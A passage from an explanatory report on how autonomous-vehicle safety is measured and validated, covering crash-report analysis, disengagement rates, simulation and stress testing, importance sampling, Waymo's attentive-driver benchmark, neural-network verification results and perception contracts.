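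The crash categories are less certain than the ratios make them look, because the language model chose the correct type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check. Its classifications also tended to follow the operators' version of events, and it identified only seven of 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used NHTSA's structured point-of-contact data for the rear-end result. Correcting the model's errors makes the difference in single-vehicle crashes larger. The finding on turns depends more heavily on the model's classifications.

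Tow records can also mislead analysts about crash severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Operators often tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. An analyst who treated every tow as a sign of a severe crash would conclude that driverless vehicles have ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

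### Operators that publish less

Federal crash reports cannot show whether a fleet is safe without mileage. A company that reports 100 injury crashes has a lower injury crash rate than one that reports ten if it drove 20 times as far. Jang notes that only a few operators publish the mileage needed to compare them. Companies also label driverless operation differently. For the type of driver, Waymo entered "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" from the reports for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

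Tesla's record is harder to interpret because a crash rate for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) measures the system together with a human who is supposed to correct its mistakes. A low rate could mean that the software rarely fails or that drivers usually catch its failures, and in the second case the rate could be much higher without a driver. Even NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its mileage. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about Tesla's vehicles, which use different sensors and software.

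### Why disengagement counts are weak evidence

Before developers remove the driver, they usually test with a trained operator who can take over. For years, California required companies to report these takeovers, called disengagements, and newspapers often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. The figure is tempting because disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a small fleet can produce a precise rate in a few months.

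A disengagement rate depends on the operators and the routes as well as the software. If one company tells its operators to take over at the slightest doubt, they might do so 100 times in 100,000 miles, including two times when the vehicle would otherwise have crashed. Another company's operators might wait longer and take over only ten times in the same distance, including five times when the vehicle would have crashed. The second company's disengagement rate would be one-tenth of the first's, although its software is more than twice as dangerous. Either company could lower its rate by testing on empty roads.

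To make the count useful, an analyst has to work out what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. This takes a simulation, as it does for a safety monitor's interventions, and the simulation also has to model how other road users would have responded. If the simulated pedestrian steps back when the real one would not have, the analyst will classify a dangerous failure as a harmless disengagement.

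Once the human operator leaves the vehicle, there are no such disengagements to count. The nearest equivalent is the number of requests for remote help, which the companies running the vehicles have declined to disclose.

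## Searching for failures in simulation and on test tracks

A fleet may drive for years before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just in front of one of its vehicles. In a simulator, engineers can recreate this situation thousands of times a day, varying the speed, distance and light, without endangering anyone. They use these tests to find failures they can fix and to estimate how often failures will occur on the road, but a test designed for one purpose is often poor at the other.

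### From a written scenario to the next test

A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". An abstract scenario puts this into a form that software can read. A logical scenario adds ranges, for example a vehicle speed of 5 to 15 metres per second and a pedestrian who appears 10 to 50 metres ahead. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so the simulator can run it.

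Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s when a pedestrian appears 22 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, it stops about 6 metres short of her. Starting from 15 m/s, it hits her at about 4.7 m/s. Engineers score each run, for instance by the smallest gap or the impact speed, and use the scores to choose the next test. Here they would try speeds between 12 and 15 m/s to find where the collisions begin.

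Testers cannot try every scenario. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion concrete scenarios, which would take almost four months to run at 1,000 a second.

### How much of the test is real

Engineers can run a scenario in several ways, and often combine them.

| Test | What is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Sensor data from an earlier drive | Recorded traffic does not react to the new software |
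| Reactive simulation | The planning software | Simulated road users may behave unrealistically |
| Generated sensor data | The planning and perception software | Artificial images and laser reflections may differ from real ones |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the vehicle's computer | Runs no faster than real time |
| Closed track | The whole vehicle and the road surface | Slow, and too dangerous for many scenarios |

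Replaying a recorded drive stops being realistic once the new software drives differently from the old. If the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the original car kept its speed, after two seconds the simulated car is 6 metres behind the position from which the cameras filmed the street. A car following closely in the recording would drive through it, because recorded traffic does not react.

Reactive simulators avoid this, but many give the planner a ready-made list of objects, so they cannot reveal that the detector would have missed a pedestrian. The software may also finish its calculations sooner in a simulator than on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's simulator delays each software module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road, so that the module rarely runs faster in simulation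 than it would in the vehicle.

Some newer simulators are neural networks, called world models. They learn from recorded drives to predict the next camera images, and sometimes lidar data, from the previous ones and the vehicle's movement. Waymo and Wayve, a British developer, have built them. A world model can add snow to a sunny street or show the view from a path that nobody drove. But its training data contain few crashes, and in its simulations a pedestrian who walks behind a van may never reappear. If the driving network learned from the same recordings, both networks may have the same gaps, and the simulator may fail to produce the scenes that the vehicle handles worst.

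Results from a simulator with realistic images may not carry over to the road, or even to another simulator. The driving models that Gao and colleagues tested did much worse in simulators other than the one their developers had used.

### Finding a failure or estimating its frequency

If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 simulations, the vehicle's crash rate is not 5%, because the search favors scenes likely to cause a crash. All 50 crashes may come from a scene that occurs once in a billion miles. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could remove hundreds of such faults and hardly improve reliability.

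Targeted scenarios do not always beat random ones, even for finding faults. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a vehicle with a single fault, which engineers repair as soon as a test reveals it. If the fault causes a failure in one of every 20,000 scenarios in ordinary driving and the budget allows 10,000 tests, tests drawn at random from ordinary driving have a 39% chance of revealing it.

Now suppose the engineers divide driving into 100 types of scenario and run 100 tests of each. The tests are more than 99% likely to reveal the fault if it affects only a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, because the vehicle then fails in 5% of those scenarios. The chance drops to 2.5% if the fault affects only a type that makes up 20% of driving, because the vehicle then fails in just 0.025% of them. Targeted testing therefore helps most when engineers already have a good idea of where the vehicle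 is weak.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only looks for crashes will find useless ones that no driving software could prevent, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead search for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. They applied the method to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

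Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each time step, the search program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors are in the car's measurements of her position and speed. The simulator moves everyone forward by one step and returns a reward, which the program uses to improve its choices through reinforcement learning. The reward is

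- 0 for a collision,
- −log(1 + M) for each step before that, and
- −10,000 − 1,000·D if time runs out without a collision.

M is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen behaviour and average behaviour, so more unusual behaviour receives a larger penalty. D is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, which guides early attempts towards near misses.

The search program found collisions in all three versions of the scenario. The car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, so the program caused collisions by having people move quickly off the kerb. Koren and colleagues chose a simple driving program that they knew was unsafe, so the experiment shows that the search works but provides little evidence about real robotaxis.

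The penalty is also only a rough substitute for probability. One step with M = 9 has a penalty of 2.3, while four steps with M = 1 have a total penalty of 2.8, so the search is biased toward the single extreme step. Under the normal distribution the researchers used for pedestrians, that step is far less likely than the four mild ones together.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing still tends to find unavoidable collisions and to repeat the same kinds of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward led the search to find a wider range of failures. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) similarly rewards simulated drivers for behaving naturally as well as for creating dangerous situations.

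Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for events in which only one fails. This is useful after retraining, when a new network may fail in scenes that the old one handled. But finding no failures does not prove that none exist, and the number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can concentrate on dangerous scenes and still estimate a failure rate, provided they correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. F(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. After N tests, the estimated probability of failure is

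P = (1/N) · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Each failure is weighted by the ratio p/q, where p is how likely the scenario is in traffic and q is how likely it is in the tests. If the tests make a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is in traffic, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a vehicle that passes a parked van fails only when three independent conditions coincide: a pedestrian steps out (one pass in 1,000), the sun is low (one in 100) and the road is wet (one in ten). The probability of failure is then 10⁻⁶ per pass. If the tests make each condition occur half the time, all three coincide in one test out of eight, so each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.125, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 tests the vehicle fails about 125 times, and the estimate is

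P = 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The standard error is about 8%. To get the same precision from ordinary traffic, engineers would have to simulate about 143 million passes.

The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate it are. If the sun is actually low in one pass out of 50, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more tests will not correct it. The tests can also miss other failures. Suppose a misread advertisement causes a second failure, also once in a million passes, and the tests don't make it more common. It has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, so the engineers will almost certainly report half the true rate. If it does appear, its weight could be as high as 7, which would raise the estimate to about 7 in 1,000.

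Such large swings become more likely as scenes become more complex. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, they can make importance sampling severely inefficient, so many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained neural networks to decide when simulated drivers should do something dangerous. Most moments in ordinary traffic provide no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a method called dense reinforcement learning. Mcity, the university's test centre, gives a driver running a red light as an example of an event the method keeps.

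The researchers then drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while its software received simulated traffic in addition to the real road. They reported that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles needed to show a death rate below the human one, the test would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the resulting rate would describe crashes in simulated traffic, so it would be wrong if, for example, real drivers ran red lights twice as often as the simulated ones.

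### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Some simulated crashes are unavoidable, so a developer needs a way to decide which ones to treat as software failures. Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such human exists, since every driver looks away from the road at times.

The model first calculates how long the driver takes to respond. Researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began:

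response time = a + b × (duration of the surprising event).

The model therefore responds faster to a child who runs into the road in half a second than to a car that pulls out over three seconds. It then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes, whereas a human would have to choose one without knowing the result. Waymo can make the model stricter by lowering the parameter *a*, and uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

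The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light, but not sensor failures. Waymo collects scenarios from human crash records, recordings of ordinary driving, its own test drives and expert analysis. Its staff reproduce most of them on a closed track with real vehicles or mannequins, record the sensor data, and build simulations from the recordings. They can then change the speeds and positions to make a conflict more urgent. They create scenarios too dangerous for the track, such as high-speed ones, entirely in simulation.

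Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause a serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but they don't report the margin.

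Whether the software passes depends on the response time chosen for the driver model it is compared with. Suppose a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 metres per second, and the software and the models all brake at 7 m/s². A model that responds in 0.5 seconds stops in time, while one that responds in 0.9 seconds hits her at 26 km/h. Software that responds in 0.7 seconds hits her at 15 km/h, so it passes only when compared with the slower model.

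Some evidence suggests that the model is a demanding standard. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and put the model in place of the driver who had to respond. In 16 such conflicts, the model avoided 10 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%. A difference of two collisions out of 16 could easily be chance, and Waymo built both the software and the model.

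Regulators face the same choice of model. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) starts from a proposed United Nations rule that an automated vehicle must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It uses simulation to estimate how often a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid a crash, but leaves open whether its driver model is appropriate. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates being careful (noticing a risk in time) from being competent (handling it well), and warns that an overly careful model would make vehicles too hesitant.

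### Checking a simulator against the road

Simulated road users can behave unrealistically even when fitted to data from real ones. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 human lane changes, then put the model in the same situation. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and kept unrealistic distances from other cars in the rest. Testing a vehicle among such drivers would expose it to unrealistic crashes and might omit the kinds that humans cause.

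The behaviour of other drivers matters just as much when engineers simulate what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one such simulated collision with a crossing car that had been hidden from view. The Waymo vehicle slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve before impact. The collision might not have happened if the other driver had also braked.

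Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. The targets are soft mannequins, so the car can hit them and keep going. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, meaning that it brakes no earlier. This is a sensible precaution against optimistic results, but it covers only about 0.5% of the scenarios and only collisions with mannequins, so it provides little evidence about high-speed conflicts between vehicles. Waymo also ran the full set about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

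Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether a simulator produces near misses at about the same rate as real driving, and illustrate it with an invented example. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25%). The engineers want to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. These results give them only 83% confidence. Running 4,000 simulations raises this to 91%, but more simulations cannot remove a bias in the simulator itself. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes the check.

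The engineers then run 50,000 simulations and get a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%. If the engineers used the narrower interval for the road, they would be claiming far more certainty than they have, unless they have other reasons to trust the simulator.

The failures can also differ even when their rates match. For example, near misses on the road might involve cyclists, while those in the simulator involve lorries. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the check is nearly useless for rare failures. If a vehicle crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which the vehicle never crashes will appear perfectly accurate. Confidence in the simulator must therefore come mainly from other evidence, such as tests of its physics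 and sensor models.

### Coverage and risk

Developers often report how many scenarios they have tested or what share of a list they have covered. Zhao and colleagues argue that such figures do not measure how safe the vehicle is. The share covered also depends on arbitrary choices. A developer who has tested 40 of 50 speed bands has 80% coverage, but can reach 100% by merging the 50 bands into five wider ones.

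To turn scenario results into a risk, engineers need to know how often each type occurs:

θ = Σᵢ θᵢ · wᵢ,

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type i, wᵢ is that type's share of driving, and θ is the overall probability of failure per scenario. Suppose a developer has tested 99 of 100 types and found that each fails once in a million scenarios. If the untested type makes up 2% of driving and fails once in 1,000, the overall rate is about 21 per million, and the untested type causes about 95% of the failures.

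Waymo's scenarios have no such weights, and Kusano and colleagues say that the tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate. They checked the list for gaps against 419 simulated collisions from drives in which a test driver had taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios and correctly concluded that its list had already covered most conflicts, but 25% is a large gap for a list of 13,000. A falling share of uncovered events in later checks would be better evidence that the list is becoming complete.

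ISO 21448's stopping rule for test drives uses the same formula as the zero-failure bound. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the test distance it gives is valid only if the routes sufficiently cover the hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

Zhao and colleagues propose that developers stop testing when the estimated remaining risk is low enough, after allowing for errors in the simulator. This is a much better rule than stopping at a coverage target, but their models are only a first step. Developers would still need reliable estimates of how often each type of scenario occurs, and those frequencies change whenever a city opens or digs up a road.

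## Mathematical verification of networks and control loops

Engineers can run any number of simulations and still miss a scenario that causes a crash. The stability analysis of the cruise-control formula, by contrast, covered every starting error. Researchers can now prove similar results for some neural networks and for some complete loops of camera, network, controller and vehicle.

### What a proof about a network says

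Such a proof has the form "for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y". X usually contains all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel value, and Y contains all outputs that give the correct class the highest score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each may change by at most 1, X contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test one by one, but a verification program can sometimes prove the statement for all of them in seconds.

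The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x + 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Let x range from −2 to 2, and let y be a steering correction that must never exceed 0.25. Then h₁ lies between 0 and 2. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The output y therefore lies between 0 − 3 = −3 and 2 − 0 = 2, so the verifier cannot rule out a violation.

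This is a false alarm, because y stays between −1 and 0. The upper bound of 2 combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is then 3. Interval bounds can be too wide, but they always contain the true range, so anything proved with them is true, apart from bugs and rounding errors.

Tighter methods, called relaxations, preserve the dependence on x by bounding each neuron between straight lines. Over this range, h₁ is at most (x + 2)/2, and h₂ is at least 0 and at least x + 1. So y is at most (x + 2)/2 and also at most (x + 2)/2 − (x + 1) = −x/2. These two limits cross at x = −1, where both equal 0.5, so the upper bound on y falls from 2 to 0.5, which is still above 0.25.

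Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem. When x is between −2 and 0, h₁ is zero, so y cannot be positive. When x is between 0 and 2, y is x − (x + 1) = −1. Both halves meet the requirement. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any part that remains undecided, often by treating a neuron's zero and positive cases separately. Fifty undecided neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations of cases, so the verifier needs bounds tight enough to eliminate most of them early.

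### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current verifiers perform. Eleven teams entered 13 programs, up from eight teams in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the program has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. In the main track, the average time limit for each group of cases ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

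The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxations with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Almost a third of the cases involved small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. Its results varied widely on the vision tasks closest to driving.

| Task | Network | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
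|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, images up to 64 × 64 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection | Reduced YOLO detector, images of 52 × 52 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classification | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 parameters, 4 inputs | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |

No program proved a network robust in any of the 45 traffic-sign cases. In 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found a small pixel change that made the network misread the sign. Most of the weights in these networks are +1 or −1, which saves computing power but may make the networks more fragile than ordinary ones.

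The VGG16 result shows that large networks can sometimes be verified. Some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change, which makes the set of inputs much smaller. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input values that may change.

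Driving networks are hard to verify because both the networks and their inputs are large. YoloP, the lane and vehicle detector in Hegde and colleagues' fault experiments, has 7.94 million weights, far fewer than VGG16. But a 1920 by 1080 camera image has 767 times as many pixels as the input to the competition's YOLO detector, whose designers had already replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to simplify verification. Bensalem and colleagues say modern networks have millions or billions of neurons and think traditional verification methods are unlikely to scale to them.

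Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to classify small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each pixel value, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8, classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%.

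Verifiers can be wrong too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can cause verifiers to return conflicting results. In 50 cases about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other programs each found 17 counterexamples. At least one case must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules permit this when a counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001. Engineers who rely on such a proof should leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

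### Following the vehicle through time

Closed-loop verification checks whether the vehicle could end up in an unsafe state, which a proof about one image cannot show. It requires a model of how the vehicle moves (the plant model), the controller, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, such as all positions outside the lane. The verifier calculates the set of states the vehicle could reach after one time step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the modelled vehicle is safe over the time steps checked.

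Small approximation errors can grow quickly in this calculation. If a car starts up to 1 metre from the lane centre and its network removes 10% of the offset at each step, the car is within 0.43 metres of the centre after eight steps. Interval bounds limit the first correction to between −0.1 and 0.1 metres but don't link each correction to its offset. The verifier must therefore allow for a car that is 1 metre out and steers another 0.1 metres outwards. Its reachable set grows by 10% per step and extends to 2.14 metres after eight. If the lane edge is 2 metres from the centre, the verifier reports a departure that cannot happen.

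A tighter method keeps the link between offset and correction and adds a small allowance for its own approximation error. With an allowance of 0.02 metres, the set shrinks by 10% and then widens by 0.02 metres at each step, so it settles at 0.2 metres. The set stops growing because the controller pulls the car back faster than the allowances add up. With a weak or unstable controller, the allowances would keep accumulating.

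A verifier can avoid this long calculation by finding an invariant, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. The verifier then only has to check that one step from any state in the set ends in the set.

### A lane-keeping car with a camera

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, used an invariant for a simulated electric car that keeps its lane by camera. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. Ordinary code then estimates the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle ψ to the lane, and the controller chooses the steering angle

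δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v),

up to a fixed maximum, where v is the speed and K a constant. The plant model calculates the next position and heading from the speed and steering angle. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and at no more than 15° to the lane, and any state more than 2 metres from the centre is unsafe. This is a generous limit, because it refers to the middle of the front axle. At 2 metres, half the car is already over the line.

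Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's possible states into regions and calculated how far LaneNet's estimates of d and ψ could stray in each region before the car's tracking error might increase. They centred each permitted range on LaneNet's typical output, to allow for its usual bias. A program-analysis tool can then check the controller's code against every estimate in these ranges. If LaneNet's estimates always stay within these ranges, the modelled car stays in its lane, but Hsieh and colleagues did not try to verify LaneNet itself.

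Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet did so. The share exceeded 90% under some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space, which they attribute to the strictness of the invariant. For example, a car that is 2 centimetres left of the centre but estimates that it is 2 centimetres to the right will steer further left, which breaks the rule against increasing the error but is harmless. They also warn that the share is not a probability of safety, since their test conditions may not occur in the same proportions on real roads.

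### Limiting a learned command with a barrier function

A control barrier function works while the vehicle is driving. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle D metres ahead, with a braking deceleration of b, one choice is

h = D − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain if the car braked fully now. The car must always satisfy

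dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts positive, it is still at least h(0)·exp(−αt) after t seconds and never becomes negative.

When the car accelerates at a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1).

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, and its learned planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². When the obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the acceleration limit is 2.5 m/s² and the command passes unchanged. At 26 metres, the limit is −1 m/s², so the car must brake gently. At 10 metres, it is −5 m/s², which is full braking.

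The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the learned one by minimising (a − a_learned)². If it also controls steering, it minimises the combined change to both commands. The filter can correct a plan gradually, whereas the checkers described earlier reject the whole plan and switch to a fallback. Like the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, the filter depends on an accurate braking limit.

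It also depends on an accurate state estimate. If the detector places the obstacle 5 metres too far away, the estimated h stays positive, but the car can still hit the obstacle at up to 7.1 m/s (25 km/h), the highest speed from which it could stop within 5 metres. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) cites a "measurement-robust" barrier function as one way to design a safe controller under imperfect perception. In this example, engineers could subtract 5 metres from every estimated distance. The car would then stop in time, though up to 10 metres early if the detector placed the obstacle too close. A margin of any size would not help if the detector missed the obstacle.

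### Small pixel changes and real pedestrians

A robustness proof for a pedestrian detector usually starts from an image that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses a woman lying in the road, a verifier might still prove that the network is robust on that image, because it also misses her after every small pixel change. A useless network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass every robustness test on photographs of pedestrians.

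The changes are also tiny compared with those on a road. In one group of 100 competition cases, the camera on an indoor robot moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements covered, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the cases. A kerb that knocks a camera bracket one degree out of line turns it 4,000 times as far. Proofs like these give some protection against sensor noise and small attacks, but little against snow or an unusual pose. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need to define the set of all images that contain one, and perceptual concepts have no such definition.

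In the taxiing cases, a second network addresses this problem by generating the camera images. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers every image the generator can produce over a range of these inputs, which is much closer to "every view from this part of the taxiway". It does not cover a shadow or a patch of dirt that the generator cannot produce.

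### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues' method does not require defining a lane in terms of pixels, and two of the four researchers developed it into perception contracts. A contract assigns each true state a set of permitted estimates. The controller must keep the vehicle safe with any permitted estimate, and the perception system must produce only permitted estimates in the environments the contract covers. Engineers can prove the first condition mathematically, but they can only test the second.

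In 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compared a perception contract to knowing that a speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver can then avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit. Contracts specify how accurate perception must be in each situation, and they replace vague requirements such as "recognise the lane" with error limits in metres and degrees. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the approach to aircraft that land by camera, and Quanta reported that Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft.

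The method provides a guarantee that testing alone cannot, as Quanta reports, but only for the controller. The guarantee for the whole vehicle still depends on tests of the perception system. Sayan Mitra, who leads the work, told Quanta that his team can give a "statistical guarantee" of whether a network meets its bounds.

Miao and colleagues show how much depends on that second condition. A vehicle on the road does not know its true state, so they trained another network, on about 5,000 examples, to produce a set of possible true states for each camera estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. They tested this on simulated adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with uncorrected learned perception it was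 safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. Acting on the riskiest state made 33 of those 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of only 2.8%.

The correction should have worked in all 45 cases if the set had always contained the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, which at ten estimates a second would mean nearly one violation every second. Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to such violations. The controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with another, although all the cars used the same perception software.

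Contracts are much harder to establish on open roads. Engineers have to decide which environmental conditions a contract covers, a choice Miao and colleagues leave to experts. To measure errors outside a simulator, engineers also need a more accurate source for the true state. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a million breaks the contract would take about 3 million independent images without a violation. Successive frames are too similar to be independent, so engineers might use one every ten seconds, which would require about 8,300 hours of driving. At ten images a second, a system that met this limit could still break the contract about once every 28 hours. As with missed detections, isolated violations would matter much less than long runs of them.

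The contracts tested so far also concern things that are nearly always present, such as a lane, a runway or one car ahead. A street may contain any number of pedestrians, and an error bound in metres does not apply to a pedestrian the detector misses. A contract could require the detector to report everyone within 50 metres, but engineers would still have to prove the original claim that it never misses anyone in that range.

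## Finding and repairing failures in a working fleet

Tests and proofs miss some failures, which first appear with passengers on board. Since 2025, Waymo has had to repair its software after robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. Its filings with NHTSA give unusually exact dates for these repairs. Waymo updated thousands of vehicles within two weeks, but in two of the cases it was still unclear months later whether the update had worked.

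### The repair cycle

If a robotaxi drives between two cones into a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything, its software may record an ordinary trip, because the car would probably not have entered if it had recognised the closure. The developer may learn of the event only from a passenger, the police, a remote agent or a program that searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes.

The quickest response to a failure is to restrict operation, for example by keeping every vehicle off freeways, which engineers can do before they know the cause. They then replay the recording of the failure to find the first module whose output was wrong. For example, if a vehicle drove into a lane closed off by cones, they can give the planner a correct list of the cones. If the planner then stays out of the lane, perception was probably at fault. If it still drives in, the planner needs work too.

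They can then change several things, each with its own side effects.

| Change | Example for closed lanes | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of operation | Keep vehicles off freeways | Longer trips on city streets |
| Map | Mark closures that road authorities have announced | Vehicles rely on the map when a crew closes a different lane |
| Rule | Forbid driving through a row of cones | A vehicle stops when police wave traffic between the cones |
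| Training data and model | Add recordings of closures and retrain | The network's output changes in unrelated scenes |

Engineers test the changed software, release it to a few vehicles and then to the rest, and watch for the failure to return.

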